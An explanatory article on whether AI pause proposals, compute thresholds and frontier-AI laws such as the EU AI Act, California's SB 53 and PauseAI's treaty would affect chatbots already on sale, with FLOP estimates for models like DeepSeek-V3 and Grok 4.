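# Would AI pauses, compute thresholds and superintelligence bans take away existing chatbots?

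## What is a chatbot made of, and which part would a pause restrict?

A chatbot is a computer program that answers questions and carries out requests in ordinary language. The best known are OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Each runs on a large language model, a network of many billions of numbers that the company has tuned on huge amounts of text. Since 2023, researchers, campaign groups and legislators have proposed to halt, cap or prohibit work on the most capable systems of this kind. Some proposals would stop training above a certain size, while others would forbid superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

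A pause usually means a temporary halt, mostly to training new models above a threshold, that lasts until a set date or until a condition is met. Today's chatbots run on models that have already been trained, so a pause on new training alone would leave them running. The effect is harder to judge when a rule also covers the release or continued service of a model, or defines training broadly enough to include routine updates to an existing one.

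### The model and the product

The name "ChatGPT" covers two things that a rule could treat differently. One is the model, a trained network stored as a fixed file of numbers called weights or parameters. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, describe training as an automated process that sets hundreds of billions to trillions of these weights, which then determine how the AI behaves. Engineers don't write that behaviour line by line and can't add a skill by typing it into the file, so changing the model itself generally requires more training.

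The other is the chatbot product, the service people use. It consists of a model plus the app or website, the written instructions the company places before every conversation, tools such as web search, safety filters, and the computers that run it all. A company can rewrite the instructions or add a tool without changing the weights. The separation isn't complete, because a safety filter is often a small model with some training of its own. A company can also put a new model under the old product name, and many users will notice only that the answers have changed.

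The separation is easiest to see where a company gives the model away. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, published the weights of its model DeepSeek-V3 alongside the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). The model has 671 billion parameters, which take up roughly 670 gigabytes at one byte each. That fits on an ordinary hard drive, but answering at a useful speed takes a server full of specialised chips. Anyone with such a server can build a different product around the same model, and copies people had already downloaded would still work if DeepSeek closed its own app. With a closed model, the company keeps the weights and users can reach the model only through its servers, so they depend on the company being willing and legally allowed to keep offering it.

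### How a chatbot is made and used

DeepSeek reported its costs stage by stage, which most developers do not, so DeepSeek-V3 can serve as the example throughout.

The first stage is pretraining. The network processes text in small pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word, and predicts the next one. After every batch, the training software adjusts the weights to improve its predictions. Pretraining DeepSeek-V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens took less than two months on a cluster of 2,048 NVIDIA H800 chips. DeepSeek then increased the amount of text the model can handle at once, first to about 32,000 tokens and then to about 128,000. The result is a base model, which continues a text fluently but makes a poor assistant.

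Post-training turns a pretrained model into a chatbot. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the model further on examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a scoring system rates them, and the software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* lists 2,664,000 chip-hours for pretraining, 119,000 for extending the amount of text the model can handle at once, and 5,000 for post-training, which is under 0.2 per cent of the total. At a rental price of two dollars per chip-hour, the total cost was $5.576 million, excluding earlier research and trial runs.

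That tiny share doesn't show how much post-training can do, or what it costs today. DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 on the base model of DeepSeek-V3 (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025), which gave users a markedly different model without a new pretraining run. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a more extensive process, in which the company used fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to train a separate specialist for each of several fields, including mathematics and coding, and then trained a single model to reproduce what the specialists can do. A rule that restricted only pretraining would therefore leave considerable room for upgrades, while one that restricted all further training would leave very little.

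The next step is deployment, which means making a model available for use. In legal texts, some writers use the word only for the first release, while others include every day of service after it. Whether a restriction on deployment covers a chatbot that has been on the market for a year can depend on which meaning applies.

To produce each answer, computers run the trained network on the user's words and generate a reply one token at a time. This process, called inference, does not change the model's weights. A company may save conversations and train on them later, but that is a new round of post-training.

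### Measuring training in FLOP

Many proposals define large training runs by the total number of arithmetic operations they use, measured in FLOP. One FLOP is a single operation, such as an addition or a multiplication. A compute threshold is an amount of training computation, such as 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP, above which a rule applies. Each step up in the exponent means ten times as much computation.

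Researchers usually estimate the total with a rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The six is the number of operations per token for each parameter in use during training. When a token passes forward through the network, each of these parameters takes part in one multiplication and one addition, according to the appendix to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3. Training also requires a backward pass to work out how each weight should change. *ScAn-Bench* (2026) puts this at twice the computation of the forward pass, which adds four operations. The rule leaves out some of the work, chiefly the attention mechanism, which relates tokens to one another. For the models in the GPT-3 paper, attention typically made up less than a tenth of the total computation.

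"Active" matters a great deal here. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, but it is a mixture-of-experts model, divided into many sub-networks of which only a few work on any given token, and just 37 billion parameters are in use at a time. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the method notes of a nonprofit institute that keeps the main public database on AI training, counts only the active ones. So:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

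Using all 671 billion parameters by mistake would give about 6 × 10^25, which is eighteen times too high and would wrongly put the model above a 10^25 threshold. *DeepSeek-R1* also gives both inputs, and the correct result is consistent with Scher and colleagues' figure of about 4 × 10^24 for R1, which contains the same base model plus further training.

DeepSeek-V3's training run thus exceeded a threshold of 10^24, but used only a third of the compute allowed under a threshold of 10^25 and a thirtieth of that allowed under 10^26. A ban on new training above 10^24 would stop a company from repeating this run, but a ban above 10^25 would not, because that threshold is ten times higher.

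Some models are too close to a threshold for the rule of thumb to show which side they are on. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 49 billion active parameters and, according to *DeepSeek-V4*, was pretrained on 33 trillion tokens, which gives 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, three per cent short of 10^25. Post-training and the attention computation that the rule leaves out could easily make up the difference. The result would then depend on the threshold's exact wording, particularly whether and how it counts post-training. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from text it generates, and *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) includes that generation in the training total, along with a second model's pass over the same text. Its terms add up to about ten operations per active parameter per generated token, compared with six in pretraining.

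### What an answer costs

Inference needs only the forward pass. *LLMCarbon* (2023), a method for estimating the carbon footprint of language models, accordingly puts it at about two operations per parameter per token. For an answer of 500 tokens, a few paragraphs of English, DeepSeek-V3 needs

2 × 37 billion × 500 ≈ 3.7 × 10^13 FLOP

The model would have to write about 89 billion such answers to use as much computation as its pretraining did. This estimate leaves out the computation needed to read the user's question, and reasoning models write long working notes before they reply, but an answer a hundred times as long would still use only a tiny fraction of the computation in a training run.

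A threshold on training compute does not count the operations used to run a model, unless a developer is having the model generate text for training, as in reinforcement learning. The training total of DeepSeek-V3 stays at 3.3 × 10^24 operations however many people use it. In the treaty that Scher and colleagues propose, inspectors would first determine whether chips are running existing AIs or training new ones.

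The same chips can train a model and run it for users (inference). Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites an estimate that inference took 44 per cent of OpenAI's computing power at the time, and an Epoch AI researcher's view that a training run of 10^27 FLOP would have tied up around half of the company's chips for three months. A limit on training would leave those chips free to serve users, but a limit on the chips themselves could reduce the computing power available for both.

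### Where known models stand

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Basis of the figure | Highest line passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | Rule of thumb, published inputs | 10^24 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 9.7 × 10^24 | Rule of thumb, published inputs | 10^24 |
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^25 | Epoch AI, from reported hardware and duration | 10^25 |
| Llama 3.1-405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | Epoch AI, from parameters and data | 10^25 |
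| Grok 4 | about 5 × 10^26 | Epoch AI, from company statements | 10^26 |

The figures for closed models are less reliable than the others. OpenAI has not published the size of GPT-4, so outsiders estimate its training compute from the hardware used. According to leaked data reported by Transformer, the company used around 25,000 of NVIDIA's A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. NVIDIA rates an A100 at 312 trillion operations per second, and if the chips achieved a third of that, the total is about 2.1 × 10^25 operations. Epoch AI uses GPT-4 as its example of a "Speculative" estimate, meaning the true value may be some thirty times higher or lower.

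When even the hardware is unknown, Epoch AI estimates training compute from test scores, and these estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average. An error that size can put a model on the wrong side of a compute threshold. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B took 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP to train, but when Epoch AI tested its method, it estimated 1.5 × 10^25 from the model's test scores. In mid-2025, Epoch AI counted 33 models above 10^25 FLOP and another 22 that it thought were below that level but could not rule out.

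xAI's Grok-3, from February 2025, was the first model above 10^26 in the institute's data. Epoch AI assumed that training Grok-3's successor, Grok 4, took 246 million chip-hours on NVIDIA H100s, based on statements by xAI that Epoch AI describes as often vague. In September 2026 Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run, as it had a year earlier.

That standstill probably reflects secrecy more than restraint, since the same institute estimates that the training compute of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) notes that developers often treat the number as proprietary. The only public estimates for the closed frontier models of 2026 seem to be informal guesses, some around 10^27.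 A regulator enforcing a compute threshold would have to get the figures from the companies.

### Four questions to put to any proposal

The word "pause" or "ban" in a title does not settle what would happen to an existing chatbot. Four details of the text do.

1. Where is the line? It may be a number of FLOP, a description of what the AI can do, or several numbers at once: MIRI's *Summary* of the treaty by Scher and colleagues, who work at that institute, lists separate ones for monitored training, for post-training and for training of any kind. One must also ask what goes into the total. R1 inherited more than 10^24 FLOP from its base model, and a rule that counts the inheritance treats it as a large model, while a rule that counts only the new training may not.

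2. Does the rule attach to training, to modifying, to first release or to continued service? A rule on training alone blocks successors. If it also covers modification, the existing model stays up but its developer cannot retrain it to fix a fault or teach it recent events. A rule on first release holds back what is still in the laboratory, and only one on continued service reaches the chatbot that people used this morning.

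3. Does it exempt earlier models, or allow them time to comply? Lawyers call this grandfathering. It matters most where a rule covers continued service, and an exemption can be fragile: if it protects a model only in the form it had on a certain date, the next round of post-training may end it.

4. Who can order a withdrawal? A text may leave existing models alone in its general rules and still give a regulator, a court or an international body the power to take a particular one off the market. Such an order works quickly against a closed model, which the company can switch off at its own servers. Against a model like DeepSeek-V3 it could close the official app and stop commercial hosts within the authority's reach, but it could not recall the copies that people have already downloaded.

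## What did the 2023 pause letter and PauseAI ask to stop?

The best-known pause proposal is *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from new technology. The institute's staff wrote it in consultation with researchers such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The letter is dated 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, and had 27,565 signatures by early May. Like the letter, PauseAI, a protest movement that announced its first demonstration that month, set its limit at GPT-4. It wanted a halt with no end date and an international agency to approve new models. Neither group asked companies to switch off ChatGPT, but PauseAI's proposal would give the agency powers that could be used on ChatGPT.

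### The letter: new training above GPT-4

The signatories asked all AI labs to stop "the training of AI systems more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. They did not ask anyone to stop releasing, selling or running a model. GPT-4 was the strongest model on the market in March 2023, so no chatbot that people could use then exceeded this limit.

The pause was to last at least six months. The signatories wanted the labs and outside experts to use that time to write shared safety rules, and governments to impose a moratorium if the labs would not stop quickly on their own. They named no event that would end the pause.

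The signatories also wanted research to shift toward making "today's powerful, state-of-the-art systems" more accurate, safe and trustworthy, among other things. Much of that work would have meant further training of models like GPT-4, so they were asking for existing chatbots to be updated as well as allowed to stay.

This leaves the text ambiguous. If OpenAI had retrained GPT-4 to be much more accurate, the result might have counted as the improvement the signatories wanted, or as a system more powerful than GPT-4, which they wanted nobody to train. In a Fortune report, *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*, Kahn (2023) noted that the letter did not define "power", but he still read it as allowing developers to keep refining their existing systems.

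Two days after his report, the Future of Life Institute addressed existing chatbots in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). Its staff wrote that the call did not imply a ban on "the use of systems that have already been placed in the market". They described the target as a very small pool of companies able to train anything larger than GPT-4. The FAQ gives only the institute's position, and signatories may disagree, according to a disclaimer at the top.

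The staff also suggested that a pause could apply to training runs above some threshold of total computation, which they said most researchers regard as a good proxy for a system's power. They didn't give a number, and OpenAI had not published GPT-4's size, so a rival lab that wanted to follow the letter in April 2023 would have had to guess the threshold.

The signatories also called for measures including new regulators, auditing and certification of AI systems, and liability for harm that AI causes. They didn't limit these measures to future models, so certification could eventually have covered ChatGPT. But that would have been ordinary product regulation, and they didn't ask companies to suspend service until it was in place.

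### What six months would have held back

A six-month pause by every lab from 29 March 2023, when Kahn's report appeared, would have ended on 29 September. The table lists the main things chatbot users gained in that period.

| Month in 2023 | What users got | Training involved | Under the pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | Web browsing and plugins for paying ChatGPT users; an iPhone app | Tools and an app around existing models | Allowed |
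| May | Google's chatbot Bard moves to a new model, PaLM 2, and opens in about 180 countries | New model, about a third of GPT-4's compute on leaked figures | Allowed |
| June | Updated GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 for developers, able to call outside programs | Fine-tuning of existing models | Unclear |
| July | Code Interpreter, with which ChatGPT runs programs and analyses files; custom instructions | Mostly tools and settings | Allowed |
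| July | Anthropic's Claude 2 | New model, size undisclosed | Probably allowed |
| July | Meta's Llama 2, with downloadable weights | New model, far below GPT-4 | Allowed |
| August | ChatGPT Enterprise | A sales plan for existing models | Allowed |
| September | Voice and image input in ChatGPT, announced on the 25th | OpenAI had finished training the image-reading GPT-4 in 2022 | Allowed |

None of the new models clearly breaks the pause. Those that outsiders can check appear smaller than GPT-4. Leaked figures for PaLM 2, 340 billion parameters and 3.6 trillion tokens, give 7.3 × 10^24 FLOP by the rule of thumb. Meta's published figures for Llama 2 give 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP. Anthropic did not disclose the size of Claude 2 but reported a score of 78.5 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. OpenAI had reported 86.4 per cent for GPT-4.

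The model with image input was not on the market in March, so the institute's assurance about systems "already placed in the market" would not have covered it. But it did not need a new training run, and the signatories objected only to training, so OpenAI could have released it on schedule.

It is harder to say whether the pause would have covered the June update, in which OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4 to recognise when it should call an outside program. The update made GPT-4 more useful without making it a different model. Under a compute threshold, the answer would depend on which training counted. If the threshold was the compute used to train GPT-4, and the total included that original training, even an hour of fine-tuning would have put the updated model over it. If only the new training counted, OpenAI could have gone on updating GPT-4 for the whole six months.

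The work that the pause would clearly have stopped was not visible to users. In May 2023 Google announced that it was training Gemini, its next large model. It released the first versions that December and the largest in February 2024. Epoch AI estimates that training the largest took about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, more than twice its estimate for GPT-4. A pause would have delayed that release by up to six months, perhaps to the summer of 2024. Users would therefore have noticed the effect after the pause had ended, when they had to wait longer for a better model, while the chatbots they already had kept gaining features.

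The wait might have been even shorter for ChatGPT users. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in April 2023 that the company was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time. *Pause For Thought*, an account of a September 2023 debate among forecasters and people worried about AI risk, reports a common view that companies already needed more than six months to prepare for their next big training run. On that view, a six-month pause was nearly useless. The organisers couldn't find a participant to defend such a pause, although many participants had signed the letter.

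Kahn reported that Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher, called the moratorium "a terrible idea" because AI was already helping people in education, healthcare and food. But developers could still have built such applications on GPT-4 or weaker models during the pause. Ng's objection holds for uses that needed a stronger model, which nobody could buy in mid-2023. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, thought by contrast that the real danger came from existing models that developers were connecting to the internet through plugins, where a mistake could cost someone money or cause physical harm. The pause would not have restricted those plugins.

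### Two demands from the same weeks that went further

On 30 March 2023 the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research and advocacy group in Washington, filed a complaint against OpenAI with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency. The center's president, Marc Rotenberg, had signed the pause letter. Unlike the letter, the complaint asked the FTC to halt further commercial releases of GPT-4 and to require an independent assessment before later releases. The Future of Life Institute summed this up as a request to stop new GPT releases.

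A halt on releases would have affected different entries in the table. Llama 2 and Claude 2 would have gone ahead because they were not OpenAI's products. ChatGPT Enterprise, image input and perhaps Code Interpreter would have had to wait for an assessment, although none of them needed a large training run. Whether the halt would have covered the ChatGPT that people were already using depends on the word "further". The natural reading leaves the current service running, but a regulator that regarded every day of service as deployment could have read the word more broadly.

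The FTC never ordered such a halt. It opened an investigation of OpenAI in July 2023, and ChatGPT stayed on sale in the United States throughout. Italy's data-protection regulator did interrupt the service in spring 2023, under privacy law.

Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded MIRI, the institute behind the draft treaty mentioned earlier. He thought the pause letter asked for too little and did not sign it. In TIME on 29 March 2023, he called for an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, with a limit on training compute that governments would lower over time. He also wanted governments to shut down all large GPU clusters, the groups of specialised chips that companies use to train their models.

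That last demand would have affected existing chatbots through their hardware. Yudkowsky was writing about training, and he described the clusters as the places where companies refine the most powerful AIs. But the same chips are also used to run chatbots, and he proposed no exemption for that use. If governments had carried out the demand literally, no law would have forbidden anyone to run GPT-4, but OpenAI would have had few or no large machines to run it on. As quoted in *Pause For Thought*, the sentence in the article that drew the most attention, about being willing "to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", concerns only clusters built by countries that stay outside an international agreement.

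David Manheim, a policy researcher who took part in the September debate, wrote afterwards that he had found "a non-trivial group" who wanted to return to the time before GPT-4 for safety reasons. That would have taken away a product that people were paying for. Most participants instead understood a pause as a ban on models trained with more compute than GPT-4. Smaller models and new uses would be either unrestricted or subject to a regulator like the one that approves medicines.

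### PauseAI's three tests

PauseAI turned the letter's vague line into numbers. In its proposal of 9 October 2024, PauseAI (2024) called for a treaty that all members of the United Nations would sign, and for an agency modelled on the one that inspects nuclear sites. Under the treaty, developers could train a general AI system more powerful than GPT-4 only if someone could guarantee its safety. A model would count as more powerful than GPT-4 if it met any one of these tests:

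- it has more than 10^12 parameters;
- its training used more than 10^25 FLOP;
- its developers expect its capabilities to exceed GPT-4's.

PauseAI wants a much longer halt than the one in the letter. In *Pausing AI Development Might Go Wrong. How to Mitigate the Risks?*, it rejects the six-month figure and says frontier training should not restart until there is broad agreement that developers know how to do it safely. It acknowledges that this may never happen, in which case such training would stay illegal permanently.

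The proposal's numerical limits count GPT-4 itself as "more powerful than GPT-4". Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train, twice the compute limit, and leaks put its size at about 1.8 trillion parameters, which is over the parameter limit. The limits may simply reflect caution, since OpenAI kept GPT-4's size secret, but by these figures they covered a model already on the market in 2023.

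A later version, from PauseAI (2025), no longer mentions GPT-4 in the rule. The pause now applies to "the most powerful general AI systems", and the third test asks whether developers expect the model to score above 86 per cent on MMLU. GPT-4, with 86.4, is just over that limit too. Here is how some models with public or estimated figures fare:

| Model | Over 10^12 parameters? | Over 10^25 FLOP? | Over 86% on MMLU? |
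|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Yes, on leaked figures | Yes, on Epoch AI's estimate | Yes (86.4) |
| Llama 3.1-405B | No | Yes | Yes (87.3) |
| DeepSeek-V3 | No | No | Yes (88.5) |
| Qwen2.5-72B | No | No | Yes (86.1) |

The last two rows show how much the exam score matters. DeepSeek-V3 used a third of the compute that the second test allows, and Qwen2.5-72B is a fourteenth of the size that the first allows. A company could have trained either model under a threshold of 10^25 based on compute alone, but not under the 2025 proposal unless somebody guaranteed the model's safety.

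PauseAI included a capability test because better data and methods can make a small model dangerous. The group admits that such a cap is tricky to enforce, since nobody knows exactly what a model can do until they have trained it. An exam score can also shift by a point or more depending on how the examiner words the questions, which is enough to move Qwen2.5-72B across the threshold.

Below these limits, PauseAI proposes a licensing system. The agency would have to approve new training runs for models above a certain size, for example 1 billion parameters. That is a very low threshold. OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019, had 1.5 billion parameters and could barely stay on topic for a page. Almost every chatbot on sale today has more than 1 billion. Training a model of that size on a trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10^21 FLOP, about 1,700 times less than the 10^25 limit.

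PauseAI says it wants a way to approve some runs so that researchers can learn from larger systems when they can show that the training is safe. The effect on existing chatbots depends on whether "new training runs" include post-training, and PauseAI does not define the term. If they do, OpenAI would need the agency's consent each time it retrained a model to fix a fault. Otherwise, a company could use post-training to improve its existing models a good deal, as DeepSeek did with R1, without seeking approval, though the capability test might still apply to the result.

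The proposal also covers the methods and hardware that keep chatbots cheap to run. Both PauseAI texts, from 2024 and 2025, suggest limits on publishing training algorithms and "runtime improvements", which are ways to get more out of a trained model when it runs. The group compares enforcement to the way states suppress illegal pornography. A limit on publication alone would still let OpenAI use improvements its own engineers found. But in its essay on the risks of a pause, the group also supports halting relevant runtime improvements themselves, as well as advances in chips. Existing chatbots would then keep running on roughly today's methods and hardware, at much the same cost per answer.

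Two more of PauseAI's proposed measures could affect current products, though neither mentions them. One would ban training on copyrighted material, which would complicate any update that needs new text. The other would make developers liable for crimes that people commit with their systems. Because this liability arises from use, it would apply to chatbots already released as well as new ones, and a cautious company might restrict or withdraw a model rather than defend it in court.

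The April 2026 version of PauseAI's proposal (PauseAI, 2026) keeps the limits on publication and adds a veto for countries. A large enough coalition could block the deployment of a superhuman AI system even after it had been judged safe, and could object to details such as the operator's instructions to the system. The veto would apply to a present-day chatbot only if someone classed that chatbot as superhuman.

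### Would existing chatbots need approval to stay?

PauseAI writes in its *FAQ* that "almost all currently existing AI would be legal under our proposal," and that most future models would be too. The group says it does not consider current models an existential threat.

The promise is weaker than it sounds. "Almost all existing AI" is a count of systems, and most AI systems are small things such as spam filters and image classifiers, so the sentence would still be true if every flagship chatbot were illegal. It also dates from a time when people could treat GPT-4 as the top of the market, as the question just below it is whether PauseAI believes that GPT-4 is going to kill us. The flagship models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are now all much more capable than GPT-4, so a limit set at its level would be far below them.

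What happens to those models depends on how one reads the deployment clauses. In the 2024 text, the agency's tasks include "granting approval for deployments", which involves testing what each model can do. Developers may deploy a model only after evaluators have found no dangerous capabilities in it.

On the narrow reading, these demands apply only to new models. The main demand is a pause on training, and the licence covers "new" training runs. The deployment clause in PauseAI's 2025 text is labelled "Pre-deployment evaluation", which makes little sense for a service that has been running for a year. The FAQ also supports the narrow reading. If this reading is right, users would not get a successor to OpenAI's present flagship, but OpenAI could keep serving that model, even though the same treaty would forbid anyone to train it again.

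On the broad reading, a current model needs approval like any other, so OpenAI would have to submit each model it serves. The proposal has no exemption for existing models, and its deployment rules set no limit on model size or training date. A model that passed once might also fail later, because PauseAI expects the list of dangerous capabilities to change as AI improves. PauseAI has no rule on whether a service could continue during the tests, which might matter more to users than the result.

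The verdict would depend on which abilities count as dangerous. PauseAI lists manipulating humans, planning strategically and writing code as examples. Taken literally, the last of these would rule out every general chatbot on sale, since they all write code. PauseAI presumably means much more advanced forms of these abilities, but it doesn't say how advanced, and some developers now give their current models high danger ratings.

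The narrow reading seems the better guide to what PauseAI wants. A group that meant to switch off ChatGPT probably wouldn't tell the public that current models pose no existential threat. But officials apply a treaty according to its wording. A single sentence exempting models already in service would settle the matter, and neither the 2024 nor the 2025 version includes one.

*Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it* notes that PauseAI US is a separate organisation with its own leadership and approach, so it can't speak for the international group's proposal. PauseAI US describes its goal as "simply not building AGI while it is dangerous to do so". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do whatever people can do with their minds. The goal is about building, which fits the narrow reading, but it leaves open what should happen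 to existing products. PauseAI US adds that it would welcome strong regulation if it cannot get a pause. Such regulation may well cover current products.

StopAI, a smaller group known for blocking the entrance to OpenAI's offices, wants a permanent ban on developing AGI, while PauseAI would allow development to resume. StopAI's early demands appear to have included destroying existing general-purpose models, which would take ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini away from their users. That is much more drastic than anything in PauseAI's texts.

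### What the polls asked

To support its proposal, PauseAI says that 64 to 69 per cent of the US public favours a pause. The upper figure matches a YouGov (2023) poll of 20,810 American adults on 3 April 2023, in which 41 per cent strongly supported a pause and 28 per cent somewhat supported one. Another 13 per cent opposed it and 18 per cent were not sure.

The interviewers first told respondents that more than 1,000 technology leaders had called for a pause on "certain large-scale AI systems" because of "profound risks to society and humanity". Then they asked about "a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development". They did not say whether existing tools would remain available. Respondents could have answered yes whether they pictured ChatGPT shutting down for six months or a delay to its successor. The word "development" suggests a delay, but a respondent with no background in AI had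 little reason to notice it.

The introduction may have raised support a little, as it gave only the case for a pause. When the pollsters repeated the question later that month, support was 58 per cent with no introduction, 61 per cent with the argument in favour, and 60 per cent with arguments on both sides, so the introduction seems to explain little of the difference from 69 per cent. Other pollsters' results vary more. PauseAI's *Polls & surveys on AI governance, safety and risks* includes a Sentience Institute survey in which 69.1 per cent supported a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development, and a Rethink Priorities survey in which 50 per cent supported a pause and 25 per cent opposed it. Morning Consult's *Most of the Public Believes Artificial Intelligence Tools Can Achieve Singularity* reports that roughly three in five supported a pause on advanced AI development.

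A newer survey question is closer to what campaigners now ask for. In Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (2025), 67 per cent of 1,509 American adults favoured a temporary pause on developing systems "that can outperform humans at most tasks" until stronger regulations are in place, and 16 per cent opposed it. This wording directs attention to future systems, but leaves unclear whether people would keep their current chatbot or whether its maker could go on updating it.

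YouGov and the Sentience Institute asked about a six-month pause, but PauseAI insists that its own pause is not a six-month one. A person could accept half a year's delay and still oppose a halt that might never end. The pollsters also didn't ask about requiring approval for deployments, the part of the proposal that could affect a chatbot already in use. Their figures are decent evidence that most Americans would accept a delay to more powerful AI, but the polls did not test how many would still agree if they would lose the chatbot they use now or have it frozen in its present state.

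## Do compute-threshold laws apply to models already released?

Most compute-threshold laws do apply to models already released, because few exempt earlier releases. But these laws mostly require paperwork and testing, which a company can do while its chatbot stays on sale. The greater risk to users comes from a few powers to suspend or withdraw a model, and from bills in the US Congress that define "deploy" so broadly that a company could break the law by continuing to offer a model it had already released.

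xAI's Grok 4 can serve as the test case. xAI released it in July 2025, and Epoch AI's estimate of about 5 × 10^26 FLOP is fifty times the European threshold and five times the usual American one. The true figure could be a third of that and still exceed both. Together with its affiliates, xAI also earns enough to count as a large developer under the American laws.

### Europe gives older models until August 2027

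The EU AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 FLOP of total training computation. Regulators presume that a general-purpose model above it poses "systemic risk", although the provider can argue otherwise. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 and Llama 3.1-405B are above this threshold but below the American one.

The EU AI Act has two terms for what people call deployment. "Placing on the market" means only "the first making available" of a model in the EU, while "making available" covers any commercial supply, including the continued supply of a model already released. Article 111(3), the transition rule for older models, uses the first term. It gives a company that placed a general-purpose model on the market before 2 August 2025 until 2 August 2027 to "take the necessary steps in order to comply". Grok 4 came out about three weeks before the cut-off, so xAI got two years to comply that it would not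 have had for a model released that September.

This extra time is not a permanent exemption. By the deadline, xAI must have technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. Because Grok 4 is above the 10^25 threshold, the company must also test it for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft. It can do all of this without interrupting the service. Users might notice Grok refusing more requests, which is a common way to make a model less useful to criminals.

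In 2026 the EU amended the Act through a package called the Digital Omnibus, mainly to postpone the rules for high-risk uses such as hiring. The Commission's proposal kept the 2027 date for older general-purpose models, and the final version appears to have kept it too.

Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, providers need not retrain an older model, or make it unlearn data, where they cannot undo what they did in the past. They may also leave gaps in their account of the training data if the information is missing or disproportionately hard to retrieve, as long as they disclose and justify the gaps. Without that allowance, a provider with poor records might have been able to comply only by withdrawing the model.

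### The state laws regulate the company more than the model

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations and has no exemption for earlier releases. Its most visible duty is to publish a transparency report when a developer deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". xAI owed no report for continuing to serve Grok 4 unchanged, because the model was already six months old when the law took effect. Without the word "new", the duty would cover continued service too, because the law defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software.

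SB 53's company-wide duties do cover older models. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The definition of that risk, reproduced in the legal database Counsel Stack, covers cases where a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model could foreseeably contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars in damage. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state. A violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million, but the law gives no official the power to order a model off the market.

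New York's legislature first passed a stronger version of its RAISE Act in June 2025, which barred large developers from deploying a frontier model if that would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". It had no exemption for models already released, so the state could have tried to use the ban against a chatbot in service. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it, and the amendments removed the ban and brought the text close to California's. From January 2027, large developers must publish frameworks and reports, notify the state of safety incidents within 72 hours and register with a new office.

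Illinois followed with SB 315, which was awaiting the governor's signature when the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compared a federal draft with the three states' laws. In a passage about transparency, outside audits and incident reports, Representative Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of a later federal bill lists SB 315 with the California and New York acts as "closely related" statutes. Grok 4's legal position in Illinois is therefore probably much the same as in California and New York.

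SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, sounded far more threatening because it contained the words "full shutdown". It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million. Before training one, a developer had to build in the ability to "promptly enact a full shutdown", which meant stopping the training, the model itself and every derivative of it that the developer controlled. The developer also had to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure.

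SB 1047 could have affected a model already in service only through a separate ban on making a covered model available if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or enable critical harm. This ban would have applied for as long as the model was in use. But no chatbot on sale at the time is known to have been large enough to be covered. Grok-3, the first known model of that size, came out five months after the veto.

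### What "deploy" means in the federal bills

Congress has passed none of the federal bills, so their wording is mainly a guide to what a future law could do. Two of them define "deploy" the same way but would treat an existing chatbot differently.

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* as S. 2938 in September 2025. In the copy kept by AGORA, a database of AI legislation, the bill applies to any system trained with more than 10^26 operations. Nobody may deploy such a system without complying with the bill's duties, and deploying means to "release, sell, or otherwise provide access to" it outside the developer's custody. The fine is at least $1,000,000 for each day of violation, with no upper limit.

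xAI sells new subscriptions every day, and each sale provides access to somebody, although one could argue that "release" refers to a single event that is over for Grok 4. That argument would not help xAI much, because the bill also requires every developer that "owns" a system above the threshold to join a testing programme at the Department of Energy, even if it is not deploying anything. Refusing carries the same daily fine.

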